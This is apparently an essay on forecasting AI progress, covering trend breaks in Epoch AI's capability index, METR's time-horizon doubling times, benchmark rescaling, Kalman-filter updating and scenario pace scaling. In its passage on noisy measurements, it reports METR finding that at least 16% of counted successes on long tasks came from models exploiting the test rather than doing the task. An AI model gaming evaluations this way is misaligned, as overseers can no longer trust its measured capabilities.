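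The study's main conclusions also held across four versions of the data. One version included only models that set a new record, and another included the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two were daily versions, which kept periods with many releases from carrying extra weight.

On the three measures that accelerated, separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best. Reasoning models began with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models, so the break changed both the level and the slope of the trend. On WeirdML, a single line predicted best. Epoch AI suggests this is because companies have not trained their models for such restricted conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so the test might have missed a break.

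The study is strong evidence against a single unchanged line, but weaker evidence about what replaced it. Several smoothly accelerating curves predicted almost as well as the two lines, and Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. There were also fewer than four non-overlapping six-month periods between June 2024 and the study's publication, so many of the errors reflect the same surprises and are not separate tests. The researchers measured how stable the rankings were by leaving out single observations or blocks of data, but they describe this as approximate and not a formal test.

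Fitting two lines also benefited from hindsight. A forecaster in late 2024 would have had to decide from one or two models that reasoning models needed a separate line. The date of the break does not identify its cause, because within a few months companies also began to use more computing power when running models and to rely more on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful answers.

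Epoch AI has since extended the ECI part of the analysis with data up to 1 September 2026, and finds that the best reasoning models have gained 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. When the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, their trend line was already 4.7 points above the non-reasoning line, which is about nine months of growth at the non-reasoning rate. Extending the non-reasoning line to June 2026 gives 143.7, but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5. About a quarter of that error comes from the initial jump and the rest from faster growth.

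The new line reaches 170 on 1 January 2027, with a 90% interval of 166 to 176 for the next record-setting model. In the September data, no model had beaten Fable 5's June score.

The old growth rate is less certain than the new one. The non-reasoning line is fitted to ten models, five of which came out after the first reasoning models. A line through the first five rises by 2.3 points a year, which would make the break much larger. But that line depends heavily on GPT-4's score of 126.2, which has a 90% interval from 120.8 to 130.1. If the true score were 120.8, the line would rise by 6.9 points a year.

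The date of the break is uncertain too. Epoch AI had earlier identified a possible acceleration near April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models. It has also said that its detection method assumes a single breakpoint and that real accelerations might be more continuous.

A total can accelerate gradually even when none of its components changes its growth rate. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) gives the combined revenue growth of leading AI companies as 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annualised 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic became a larger part of it. If one company grows 3.5-fold every year and another, which starts with a tenth of their combined revenue, grows tenfold, their total grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in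 the second and 6.6-fold in the third. A break test on the total could indicate a change that neither company experienced, so the forecaster should project the two separately.

### METR's faster doubling time

METR's estimates of the doubling time for time horizons have fallen since Kwa and colleagues reported seven months. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, August 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. METR published new estimates in January 2026 with Time Horizon 1.1, its larger set of tasks. The latest fit is in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which describes METR's data as of October.

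| Period | Original tasks | Time Horizon 1.1 | Latest fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 188 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) | 129 days (104–158) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | |

The ranges are 95% intervals, and the latest figure for the whole period comes from Poleg, whose site charts the same data. The choice of row greatly affects a projection. Over one year, a doubling time of 196 days multiplies the horizon by 3.6, 129 days by 7 and 89 days by 17. Cotra set her forecast for 2026 above the long-run trend because of this ambiguity.

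The table does not test for a break, because each period contains the ones below it. A test would compare the years before 2023 with the years after. But only three models fall in the earlier period, GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, and METR did not measure them again with the new tasks. The January estimates covered 14 models, of which 11 had set records. Since nobody chose 2023 or 2024 as a break date before seeing the data, the test should use the higher cut-off for break dates found by searching the data.

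A single trend line can hide a change in slope. When METR changed its tasks, the estimated doubling time for the whole period stayed at 196 days, although the estimate for the period since 2023 fell by 34 days. The only sign of this in the whole-period trend was a slightly worse fit.

Applying the seven-month rule to earlier models gives a rough version of the backward test. The table compares a later model's measured horizon with the projection from doubling an earlier model's measured horizon every 196 days until the later model's release.

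| Forecast from | Forecast for | Error in doublings, original tasks | Error in doublings, Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | −0.3 | +0.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | +1.0 | +1.0 |

The rule was close for almost two years and then missed by a whole doubling in nine months. If a constant bias had caused the second error, the first would have been about +2.6 doublings, so a change in the trend is the better explanation. The evidence is thin, however. Kwa and colleagues estimated the seven-month rate partly from the models in the first row, so a good fit there was likely. The second row depends on one model, Opus 4.5, whose 95% interval under Time Horizon 1.1 runs from 170 to 729 minutes. At the bottom of that range, the error would be only +0.1 doublings.

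### New tests that look like new trends

The new tasks changed METR's trend by more than the average miss in the worked series. They shortened the doubling time from 165 to 131 days, which adds about 0.6 doublings a year, even though the two estimates use mostly the same models. METR's horizon estimate rose for GPT-5 and rose by 11% for Opus 4.5, but fell by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4. Between the November 2023 version of GPT-4 and Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled 5.1 times on the original tasks and 6.5 times on the new ones. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and therefore a slightly different trend.

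Costa measured this difference in the August 2026 audit by comparing seven models' horizons on both versions. The logarithm of the new horizon rose by 1.206 for each unit increase in the logarithm of the old one (95% interval 1.021 to 1.390), so each doubling on the old scale corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one. The increase would have been exactly 1 if the new tasks had multiplied every horizon by the same factor.

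A forecaster who joined the two scales without adjustment would see a slope change caused entirely by the test. If this had happened at year 0 of the worked series, the projected growth of 1 should have been 1.206 on the new scale. The average excess would then shrink from 0.325 to 0.12, which could easily be due to chance.

Seven models are too few to estimate the conversion factor precisely. Costa calculates that this comparison would reliably detect only departures of about 25% or more from a one-for-one relationship, and that detecting a 10% departure would take about 31 models. The slope also depends on how scores are expressed. For six models tested on both MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, the slope was 0.976 when Costa converted scores to log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers), 1.312 for raw percentages and 1.984 for logarithms of the scores. Depending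 on which of these they used, an analyst could conclude from the same six models that the scale was unchanged or that it had stretched to about twice its length.

Most of the evidence also comes from one source. METR's programme supplied 52 of the 71 quantitative results (73%) in Costa's audit. If its tasks distort the trend, the results for many models will be distorted in the same way, and measuring more models on those tasks won't reveal the problem.

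Time Horizon 1.1 still relies on some rough estimates of how long tasks take people, and METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in human times through to the final estimates. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were much less stable, and accounting for people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor shifts the trend line without changing its slope. The slope would change if, for example, METR had recruited more capable people for the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not check.

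Difficulty for AI also doesn't rise evenly with the time a task takes humans. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated this relation from 228 tasks and 26 AIs, and found that tasks taking humans 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. If AI improved steadily, its horizon would double several times in quick succession as models passed through that range, then grow more slowly again.

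Fithian's flat range may explain part of the 2024 speed-up, since horizons rose from 3.6 minutes for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 to 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But growth did not slow afterwards. Claude Opus 4.6 came out a year after Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a horizon of about 12 hours, which implies a doubling time of roughly 97 days. Even the bottom of its wide interval, 5.3 hours, implies 144 days. These doublings took place above the flat range, so it can't explain them.

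A broader objection is that the ECI and the time horizon accelerated together because their tests changed in the same way. The August 2026 essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* notes that many new benchmarks appeared in 2024, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. Reasoning models are strongest in these subjects, and the new benchmarks distinguish between similar models more sharply than the old ones.

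Epoch AI's *Methodology* shows that scores rise with capability much faster on some benchmarks than on others. A model needs about 35 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. The index allows for this by estimating a slope for each benchmark. If it underestimates the slope of a steep benchmark, it will overstate a modest improvement, and the more benchmarks this happens on, the faster progress will seem.

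According to the essay, METR's suite similarly combines two kinds of task. About a quarter of its tasks are very short single actions, and most of the rest are longer tasks that require many correct actions in a row. A small gain in reliability on each action greatly improves performance on the longer tasks. Models improving at a steady rate would therefore start to show faster gains on the suite once they had mastered the short tasks, which happened in about 2024. The essay treats WeirdML, where Epoch AI found no acceleration, as a rough control because it is a single benchmark that separates models gradually.

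This explanation fits the evidence about as well as a real acceleration does, because both predict faster growth on the first three measures and neither predicts it on WeirdML. But it weakens the claim that several independent measures confirm the break. The essay calls the evidence for its account of the ECI far from conclusive. A better check would give models from before and after 2024 a fixed set of tasks that distinguishes among weak models as sharply as among strong ones.

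A simpler problem is that ECI scores get revised. Epoch AI estimates them all together, so a model's score can move even if none of its own results have changed, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*. In November 2026 Epoch AI also switched the index to a new statistical model. The current scale fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and places every other model relative to those two. A forecaster who compares an old projection with a new score may be measuring the effect of the revision rather than the accuracy of the projection. The projection and the whole record should be on the same version of the scale before anyone tests for a break.

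### Breaks that the test can't show

As models approach the top of a benchmark, their scores become a less precise measure of their ability. *A benchmark is a sensor* illustrates this with a simplified version of the ECI. A score of 50% on the hardest part of FrontierMath implies an index value of 161.6, give or take 0.75, while a score of 95% implies 176, give or take 4. With an error that large, the benchmark cannot distinguish a model several months ahead of the trend from one several months behind it.

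METR's time horizons have reached this stage, which is why the interval for Opus 4.6 was so wide. The newsletter Understanding AI quotes METR's David Rein as saying that "extremely noisy" was meant literally. Even a correction to the analysis can matter at this end of the scale. When METR fixed a curve-fitting mistake in March, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from about 14.5 hours to 12, or by 0.27 doublings. Metavert adds that METR reviewed the runs counted as successes on tasks longer than eight hours and judged at least 16% illegitimate because the model had exploited the test instead of doing the task.

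Unmeasured models can also hide a break. METR does not measure every release, and it lists Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 among the models without a time horizon. Its latest fitted doubling time of 129 days is therefore weak evidence of whether growth changed after the spring of 2026.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present METR's newest results, from 20 November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and write that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks than the old suite. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that require judgement. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse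 than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Epoch AI gave a similar warning about its April study. The three measures that accelerated concentrate on programming and mathematics, where software can check answers and companies can therefore train models by rewarding correct ones. A forecaster who accepts the break has good reason to use the faster rate for coding and mathematics, but no measured break justifies using it for work that is harder to check.

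## How far to move a projection after a miss

A forecaster who accepts that a projection was too low still has to decide whether to change the starting level or the slope, and the right choice depends on whether the surprise will last. In the worked series, the forecaster projected 4 doublings by year 4 and the outcome was 5.3. Depending on how the forecaster interprets that miss, the forecast for year 8 could be anywhere from 256 to about 1,550 times the starting value.

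### Three models of a miss

If shocks fade, the quantity varies around a fixed line. Farmer and Lafond write this model as

outcome in year t = starting level + slope × t + shock in year t

Each year's level reflects only that year's shock, so the forecaster keeps the old trend line and still projects 8 doublings for year 8. Even if shocks fade slowly, a distant forecast changes little. The gap of 1.3 doublings at year 4 shrinks to 0.08 by year 8 if half of each deviation survives into the next year, and to 0.85 if nine-tenths survives.

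If shocks last, as when a better training method helps every later model, the quantity follows a random walk with drift. The forecaster then restarts from 5.3, adds four more doublings at the old rate and gets 9.3.

If the slope is uncertain or drifts over time, the miss is evidence about both the level and the slope. A forecaster who fully accepts the recent average of 1.325 doublings a year projects 5.3 + 4 × 1.325, or 10.6 doublings. One who moves the slope only part of the way, to 1.21, projects about 10.1.

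| Treatment of the miss | Slope from year 4 | Forecast for year 8, in doublings | Multiple of the starting value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the old line | 1 | 8 | 256 |
| Move the level only | 1 | 9.3 | about 630 |
| Move the level and part of the slope | 1.21 | 10.1 | about 1,120 |
| Move the level and the whole slope | 1.325 | 10.6 | about 1,550 |

The choice of slope matters more for longer-range forecasts. Replacing the old slope with the new one adds 0.3 doublings to the forecast for year 5, 1.3 for year 8 and more than 3 for year 14. A forecaster who cares only about next year can adjust the level and worry less about the slope.

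### Moving the slope part of the way

The figure of 1.21 combines the forecaster's initial estimate of the slope with what happened afterwards. Suppose the initial estimate was 1, with a standard deviation of 0.2 (a variance of 0.04). The four yearly steps averaged 1.325. If each year's shock has a standard deviation of 0.3, the variance of that average is 0.3²/4, or 0.0225.

Let K be the share of the gap between the two estimates that the forecaster closes:

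new slope = old slope + K × (observed average − old slope)

If the two estimates have independent errors with variances a (old) and b (observed), the new slope has variance (1 − K)²a + K²b. This is smallest when

K = a / (a + b)

Each estimate therefore gets a weight inversely proportional to its variance. Bayes' rule gives the same answer if both estimates follow normal distributions. In the worked series, K is 0.04/(0.04 + 0.0225), or 0.64, and the new slope is 1 + 0.64 × 0.325, or 1.208. The algebra is the same as for partially correcting a biased forecaster.

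The new slope has a variance of (1 − K) × 0.04, so its standard deviation is 0.12. Over four years, this uncertainty and the four future shocks give the year-8 forecast a standard deviation of 0.77 doublings. An interval of two standard deviations on either side of the forecast runs from 8.6 to 11.7, which includes both 9.3 and 10.6 but not the old line's 8.

The result depends heavily on how sure the forecaster was beforehand.

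| Standard deviation of the prior slope | K | New slope | Forecast for year 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.31 | 1.10 | 9.7 |
| 0.2 | 0.64 | 1.21 | 10.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.80 | 1.26 | 10.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.92 | 1.30 | 10.5 |

A standard deviation of 0.2 gives the prior as much weight as 2.25 years of data. If the forecaster had ten earlier years with average growth of 1 and trusted them fully, the standard deviation would be 0.09 and the new slope would be only 1.09. Someone who has that record and still uses 0.2 is treating most of the older data as out of date. That may be sensible for AI, but the forecaster should decide it before seeing the miss, because afterward it is easy to choose whichever prior gives the preferred answer.

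Larger yearly shocks also justify a smaller move after the same miss. In Farmer and Lafond's data, the prices of transistors, memory chips and hard disks fell quickly, with yearly shocks of about 0.35 to 0.55 doublings. If the shocks in the worked series were 0.5, K would drop to 0.39, the slope to 1.13 and the year-8 forecast to 9.8.

### Updating every year with a Kalman filter

The forecaster can update every year instead of waiting four years, using each year's estimate as the prior for the next. *An Elementary Introduction to Kalman Filtering* (2017) explains that combining estimates one at a time is as good as combining them all at once. The Kalman filter, which engineers use to track moving objects from noisy measurements, repeats this calculation every time a measurement arrives. *Pen and Paper Exercises in Machine Learning* (2022) describes the new estimate as the old prediction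 plus the prediction error multiplied by a number called the Kalman gain. For the slope of the worked series, the gain is K, recalculated each year.

| Year | Growth observed | Slope expected | Surprise | Gain | New slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 1.000 | +0.300 | 0.31 | 1.092 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.092 | +0.108 | 0.24 | 1.118 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 1.118 | +0.282 | 0.19 | 1.171 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 1.171 | +0.229 | 0.16 | 1.208 |

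The final slope is again 1.208. The gain falls every year because the forecaster becomes more certain of the slope, and by year 10 the gain would be 0.08. A surprise of 0.3 that moved the slope by 0.09 in year 1 would move it by 0.02 in year 10.

That is right only if the true slope never changes. If it drifts, old data become less informative over time, and the forecaster has to keep responding to new data. *Linear and Non-linear Estimation Techniques* (2014) shows that the gain stays large when the tracked quantity varies a lot and falls towards zero when it doesn't. Suppose the slope of the worked series drifts randomly each year, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The forecaster then adds 0.01 to the variance of the slope before each update, and the gain settles at about 0.28. After four years the estimated slope is 1.26 and the year-8 forecast is 10.3. The forecast's standard deviation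 rises from 0.77 to about 1.03 doublings, because the slope may drift further before year 8.

The learner in the first section moved a fifth of the way towards each new result. That is the best fixed share in the long run if the slope drifts by about 0.07 a year. A forecaster who always moves a fifth of the way implicitly assumes a certain amount of drift.

The same rule applies to the level when measurements are noisy. So far the forecaster has restarted from the latest value as if it were exact, but METR's estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 has a standard deviation of roughly 0.9 doublings. Suppose a forecaster had expected 6 hours, with a standard deviation of half a doubling. The gain is 0.25/(0.25 + 0.81), or 0.24, so the forecaster should move up 0.24 doublings and restart from about 7 hours. Restarting from 12 would carry the whole measurement error into every later forecast.

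### Tests on 53 technologies

To test which of these models works best in practice, Farmer and Lafond used hindcasts, which are forecasts for past dates that use only earlier data. They collected costs for 66 technologies, from beer and milk to solar panels and DNA sequencing, and kept the 53 that had improved by a statistically significant amount. For each year, they estimated the slope from the five most recent yearly changes and projected costs up to 20 years ahead, producing 6,391 forecasts in total.

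Forecasts that restarted from the latest value beat those that kept a fixed trend line by the most at short horizons. Farmer and Lafond add that Nagy and colleagues had earlier used fixed lines on similar data and produced less accurate short-term forecasts. A fixed line does worse when shocks last because the forecaster ignores the known gap between the line and the latest value.

The errors grew with the horizon about as fast as the formula in the first section predicts. The table uses that formula, where s is the standard deviation of a single year's shock.

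| Years ahead | Standard deviation with 5 yearly changes | With 16 yearly changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 s | 1.0 s |
| 4 | 2.7 s | 2.2 s |
| 10 | 5.5 s | 4.0 s |
| 20 | 10.0 s | 6.7 s |

A longer history barely improves next year's forecast, but it cuts the typical error at 20 years by a third. The formula also assumes that the forecaster knows s. Estimating s from the same five changes doubles the expected squared error relative to the estimated s, so forecast intervals based on short records should be even wider.

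The actual squared errors were about twice as large as this simple model predicts. Farmer and Lafond explained the difference with serial correlation in yearly growth. In their extended model, each year's change contains a new shock v and a fraction θ of the previous year's shock:

change in year t = slope + v in year t + θ × v in year t − 1

A θ of 0.63 matched the errors well at almost every horizon. Averaging separate estimates for each technology gave only 0.25, but these estimates were unreliable because the series were short. Part of the correlation between successive cost changes may come from how people record costs. Many figures were yearly averages, and averaging a random walk this way makes successive changes correlated even if the shocks are independent. That correlation approaches 0.25, close to the correlation of 0.24 implied by a θ of 0.25. AI forecasters face the same problem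 with yearly averages of compute prices or revenue.

Allowing for serial correlation barely changes the central forecast. The extended model reduced Farmer and Lafond's forecast errors by only a few percent, even one year ahead. In the worked series, with θ at 0.63 and the slope kept at 1, the last shock adds about 0.1 doublings in year 5 and nothing after that, so the year-8 forecast rises from 9.3 to 9.4. But its standard deviation rises from 0.6 to 0.78, because a shock tends to be followed by another in the same direction.

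Serial correlation also weakens the evidence that the slope has changed. At this level, it raises the variance of the four-year average from 0.0225 to 0.038. That lowers K from 0.64 to 0.51, the slope to 1.17, and the forecast for year 8 to about 10. A forecaster who sees several good years in a row should therefore widen the interval and move the slope a little less.

Farmer and Lafond did not model structural breaks, but they kept the series that contain several clear ones, so their measured errors include those caused by breaks. They concluded that breaks are not large or common enough to make forecasting impossible. The forecasts also showed little overall bias. At long horizons progress tended to be slightly slower than projected, but up to 11 years ahead the difference could easily have been chance. Extending trends does not by itself produce forecasts that are too low, so a run of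 low AI forecasts needs another explanation.

These results may be too favourable to steady trends. Farmer and Lafond used the full record to decide which technologies had improved significantly, which could have removed some whose early progress later stopped or reversed. Most of the 53 technologies were chemicals and other products that improved much more slowly than AI. This selection affects the case for trusting an old slope much more than the case for restarting from the latest value.

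### Projecting from time or from cumulative production

A forecaster who distrusts a time trend might project from its cause instead. For manufactured goods, the proposed cause is usually production experience. Wright's law holds that unit cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. If the time trend and Wright's law gave the same forecast, they might seem like two pieces of evidence for it.

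*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) compared the two methods on 51 of the same technologies. In the vast majority of cases, the errors had the same sign and a similar size, even though the Wright's law forecasts used actual future production, which nobody could have known at the time. The extra information made those forecasts only slightly better.

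The two methods give similar projections because cumulative production usually grows smoothly. If its logarithm rises by r each year, and the logarithm of cost changes by ω for each unit of that rise, then the logarithm of cost changes by ω × r every year, which is a straight trend over time. Production can vary a lot from year to year, but adding it up smooths out the variation. Lafond and colleagues derived an approximate formula for this smoothing, which implies that if production grows by about 10% a year, the growth rate of cumulative production has a standard deviation only about 22% as large as that of production's growth rate. For solar panels, the two methods projected almost identical yearly falls in the logarithm of price, 0.1209 and 0.1213.

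If a projection from time and a projection from a steadily growing input miss together, the two misses provide little more evidence than one. The same is likely true of AI capability projected from dates and from training compute. Both projections will be too low if, for example, a new training method gets more out of the same compute.

The two methods diverge when growth in the input changes. If growth in training compute slows because runs reach their maximum useful length, only a projection from compute, not one from dates, will show slower progress. AI Futures Project gives this as a reason for projecting AI companies' revenue from capability instead of time, since its model can then include slower growth in data centres. But projecting from an input means forecasting that input too, and Lafond and colleagues caution that the link between production and cost may not be causal.

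### How many years of data to use

Forecasters also decide how far to move the slope when they choose where the record starts. A longer record averages out more noise, but it makes the slope slower to respond to a change in growth because it includes years when growth may have been different.

If the slope never changes, a window of m yearly changes gives an estimate with variance s²/m, so the longest window is best. If the slope drifts randomly by d each year (one standard deviation), the older years also mislead the forecaster. The variance of the error in next year's slope is then

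s²/m + d² × (m + 1)(2m + 1)/(6m)

As the window gets longer, the noise term shrinks and the drift term grows. Their sum is smallest when the window length m is about 1.7 × s/d. With yearly shocks of s = 0.3 and drift of d = 0.1, the best window is five years. With d = 0.03, it is 17 years.

| Years in the window | Typical error in the slope, no drift | Typical error in the slope, drift of 0.1 a year |
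|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| 20 | 0.07 | 0.28 |

With drift, the error changes little between windows of five and ten years, so avoiding very short or very long windows matters more than the exact choice. The Kalman filter does slightly better than any of these windows, with a typical error of 0.19, because it gives older years gradually less weight instead of dropping them all at once.

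After a sudden break in growth, a forecaster can use only the data since the break or keep the older data too. Suppose growth in the worked series averaged 1 for ten years and then rose permanently to 1.325. Using only the four years since the break gives a typical error of 0.15, while using all 14 gives 0.25. If growth had risen by only 0.1, the typical errors would be 0.15 and 0.11, so even a forecaster who is certain that a small break occurred may do better by keeping the older data.

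Farmer and Lafond tried windows of 4, 8, 12 and 16 yearly changes, and the errors fell as the window got longer, roughly as they would if the slopes were constant. Windows of up to 35 changes gave similar results, though only five technologies had enough data for the longest windows. That supports long windows for ordinary technologies. AI capability is a harder case because Epoch AI found that a single line did not fit the record well.

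*Q1 2026 timelines update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project shortened their estimates of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months respectively. They did so because METR's new version of the test showed a faster trend, new models had continued the fast growth since 2024, and they had analysed the existing data further. METR's fit to the new test from 2024 onward implied a doubling time of about 3 months. Measured in doublings per year, Kokotajlo moved 43% of the way towards that rate and Lifland 25%.

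But part of each revision reflects the switch to a new test rather than a forecasting miss. Dividing the old estimate of 5.5 months by Costa's conversion factor of about 1.2 gives about 4.6 months on the new scale, which accounts for almost all of Lifland's revision and more than half of Kokotajlo's. The factor is uncertain, but a forecaster should still make this adjustment before estimating how much the new models added.

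Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon that AI would need to reach a milestone called Automated Coder from three years to one, at an 80% success rate, because Opus 4.6 was so impressive. At this milestone, an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The change removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at the new rate. The results for Opus 4.6 had also contributed to that faster rate. Using one model both to speed up the trend and to lower the target risks counting the same surprise twice, unless its performance on real work provided evidence that its measured horizon did not.

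Very short windows can produce extreme slopes. In August, AI Futures Project considered surveys in which Anthropic employees estimated how much AI sped up their coding. The estimate rose from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months. A factor of 1 means no speed-up, so the group tracked the excess over 1, which grew from 0.25 to 3. That implies a doubling time of about two months, based on only two surveys. The first figure was a median from heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool and the second was a geometric mean, so the two may not be comparable.

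The group treated part of the rise as a one-time jump and lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months, because the model behind the second figure was above its developer's long-term trend. Kokotajlo used five months, partly in deference to other researchers who thought growth was slower. Kokotajlo also put the current speed-up at 2 times and the level needed for Automated Coder at 20 times, so the excess over 1 would have to double 4.2 times. Starting from mid-August 2026, that would take until about April 2027 with a doubling time of two months, November 2027 with 3.5 months and May 2028 with five.

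### Scaling a whole scenario by its pace

Instead of adjusting one trend at a time, the AI Futures Project also adjusts the whole *AI 2027* scenario. AI Futures Project describes the method in four steps: write a detailed scenario, wait, estimate how fast events are moving compared with the scenario, then speed up or slow down the rest of the forecast accordingly. In the formula behind the group's August update, the new date for a milestone is

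new date = start + (scenario date − start) / pace

The scenario started in April 2025, and the group dated its Automated Coder to the start of 2027, 1.75 years later. At 75% of the scenario's pace, those 1.75 years become 2.33, which moves the date to mid-2027. A pace of 60% moves it to early 2028.

This method adjusts the projection to the current level and fully adopts the newly observed pace, so it assumes that events will keep falling further behind schedule at the same rate. In the group's grading of 2025, for example, events moved at 65% of the scenario's pace and were about three months behind by the end of that year.

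| Assumption | Full coding automation | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Original scenario | Start of 2027 | End of 2027 |
| Delay remains, pace returns to 100% | About April 2027 | About April 2028 |
| Pace stays at 65% | Late 2027 | Mid-2029 |
| AI Futures Project's further adjustment | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |

The further adjustment allows for slower growth in training compute and in the number of human researchers. It relies on outside information because the observed pace can't show whether growth will slow, and it makes the forecast later than the pace alone would.

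Pace scaling can go badly wrong if the error was in the starting point. Suppose a scenario correctly assumes that a quantity doubles every year, but the quantity started half a doubling lower than the scenario assumed. After one year it is half a doubling above the scenario's starting value instead of a full doubling, so the measured pace is 50%. The method then moves a milestone from year 4 to year 8, although the quantity will reach it in year 4.5. After two years the measured pace is 75%, and it keeps rising towards 100%.

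The AI Futures Project acknowledges that pace is a less natural measure of the research speed-up, whose starting estimate it has since lowered. A fixed delay could explain why the overall pace rose from 65% to 70–90% between the two gradings. If events were three months behind at the end of 2025 and then moved at exactly the scenario's speed, the measured pace in mid-August 2026 would have been about 81%. Progress could also have sped up, and the group had removed some old predictions, so a forecaster can't tell from the two figures why the pace rose. But a forecaster should check whether the measured pace is rising before assuming that the delay will keep growing.

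A single pace also requires every part of the scenario to be early or late by the same proportion. In the first grading, compute was mostly on schedule while the research speed-up was far behind. In August, the largest error was in public attention to AI, which has little direct effect on how soon AI can write all of a company's code. Including that error still lowers the pace and delays the coding forecast. A forecaster could instead give each milestone its own pace, based on the quantities that drive it, though each estimate would then rest on fewer predictions.

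A partial update is a natural improvement. A forecaster who moved halfway from 100% to the measured 65% in February would have assumed a pace of 82.5% from then on. Combined with the delay so far, that puts full coding automation in mid-2027, the same date that the group's formula gave in August at a pace of 75%. A single match could easily be luck. Kokotajlo used the August result more cautiously than the formula did, since most of the forecast came from other methods and the pace calculation brought it forward by only one month.

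## What forecasters learn from past misses

A forecaster who only partly corrects a growth rate after a miss will often miss on the same side again. People defend forecasters with such a record in two ways. One defence is that they are rational but still learning, because someone who doesn't know how a quantity behaves can miss in one direction for years. The other is that they notice their misses and correct for them, so old errors are a poor guide to today's forecast. The run of misses may well continue if forecasters are still learning, but it has probably ended if they have already corrected themselves.

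### Rational forecasters who miss for decades

Professional economic forecasts often fail the standard tests of rationality. Farmer and colleagues studied two American examples. Between 1981 and 2019, average forecasts of the three-month Treasury bill rate in the Survey of Professional Forecasters were 0.7 percentage points too high at four quarters ahead, and about 30% of each one-quarter error carried over into the next. When the Congressional Budget Office forecast high growth four or five years ahead, growth tended to turn out low.

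The tests assume that forecasters know the true process behind the data. Farmer and colleagues dropped that assumption and simulated forecasters who learn by Bayes' rule. These forecasters treat the interest rate as the sum of a long-run level that follows a random walk and a temporary deviation that fades. They don't know how fast deviations fade or how much of each surprise is permanent.

When the simulation starts in 1951, the forecasters believe that a typical deviation halves in about eight months and that permanent shocks account for only about 9% of the variance of surprises. Those beliefs were reasonable given the history, because the United States had mostly been on a gold or silver standard and the yield on long-term British government bonds had stayed below 6% since 1727. American rates then rose for three decades and fell for almost four.

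Suppose the rate falls from 5% to 3%, and a forecaster treats the whole fall as temporary, expecting a third of the gap to remain after a year. The forecast is then 4.3%. If the rate stays at 3%, that forecast is 1.3 points too high, and the next one will also be too high. Both the real and the simulated forecasters repeatedly made this kind of error when rates fell in 1985–87, 1991–93 and 2001–03. Stock-market analysts similarly expected growth in AI capex to return to normal.

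The simulated forecasts reproduced most of the real pattern, including an average four-quarter error of −0.51 points, compared with −0.70 in the survey. But Farmer and colleagues chose the starting beliefs that best matched the real errors. Their result therefore shows that rational learning could have produced the errors, but the argument that it did produce them depends on how plausible those beliefs were in 1951.

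The simulated forecasts matched the Congressional Budget Office's (CBO's) less closely. In this case, the simulated forecasters had to learn how much of a fall in output is permanent. Like the CBO, they expected unusually fast growth after the 2008–09 recession, and it didn't come. But their two-year forecasts were too high by 1.65 points on average, while the CBO's were too high by only 0.27.

To measure how slow learning can be, Farmer and colleagues also generated 500 artificial interest-rate histories from a known process, each almost 70 years long. Forecasters who began by underestimating how long changes last were still far from the truth at the end. Those who began by overestimating it made the opposite errors, revising too much and tending to miss in alternating directions. Learning was slow partly because slow-fading deviations and large permanent shocks look alike in quarterly data.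 Learning was much quicker without the permanent shocks but still took decades.

An average growth rate is much easier to learn. In the worked series, suppose true growth is 1.325 doublings a year, the yearly shock has a standard deviation of 0.3, and a forecaster initially estimates growth at 1 doubling a year. The table gives the expected miss in the next one-year forecast, depending on how sure the forecaster was of that initial estimate.

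| Years of data | Starting standard deviation of 0.2 | Starting standard deviation of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.325 | +0.325 |
| 4 | +0.117 | +0.225 |
| 10 | +0.060 | +0.154 |
| 20 | +0.033 | +0.101 |

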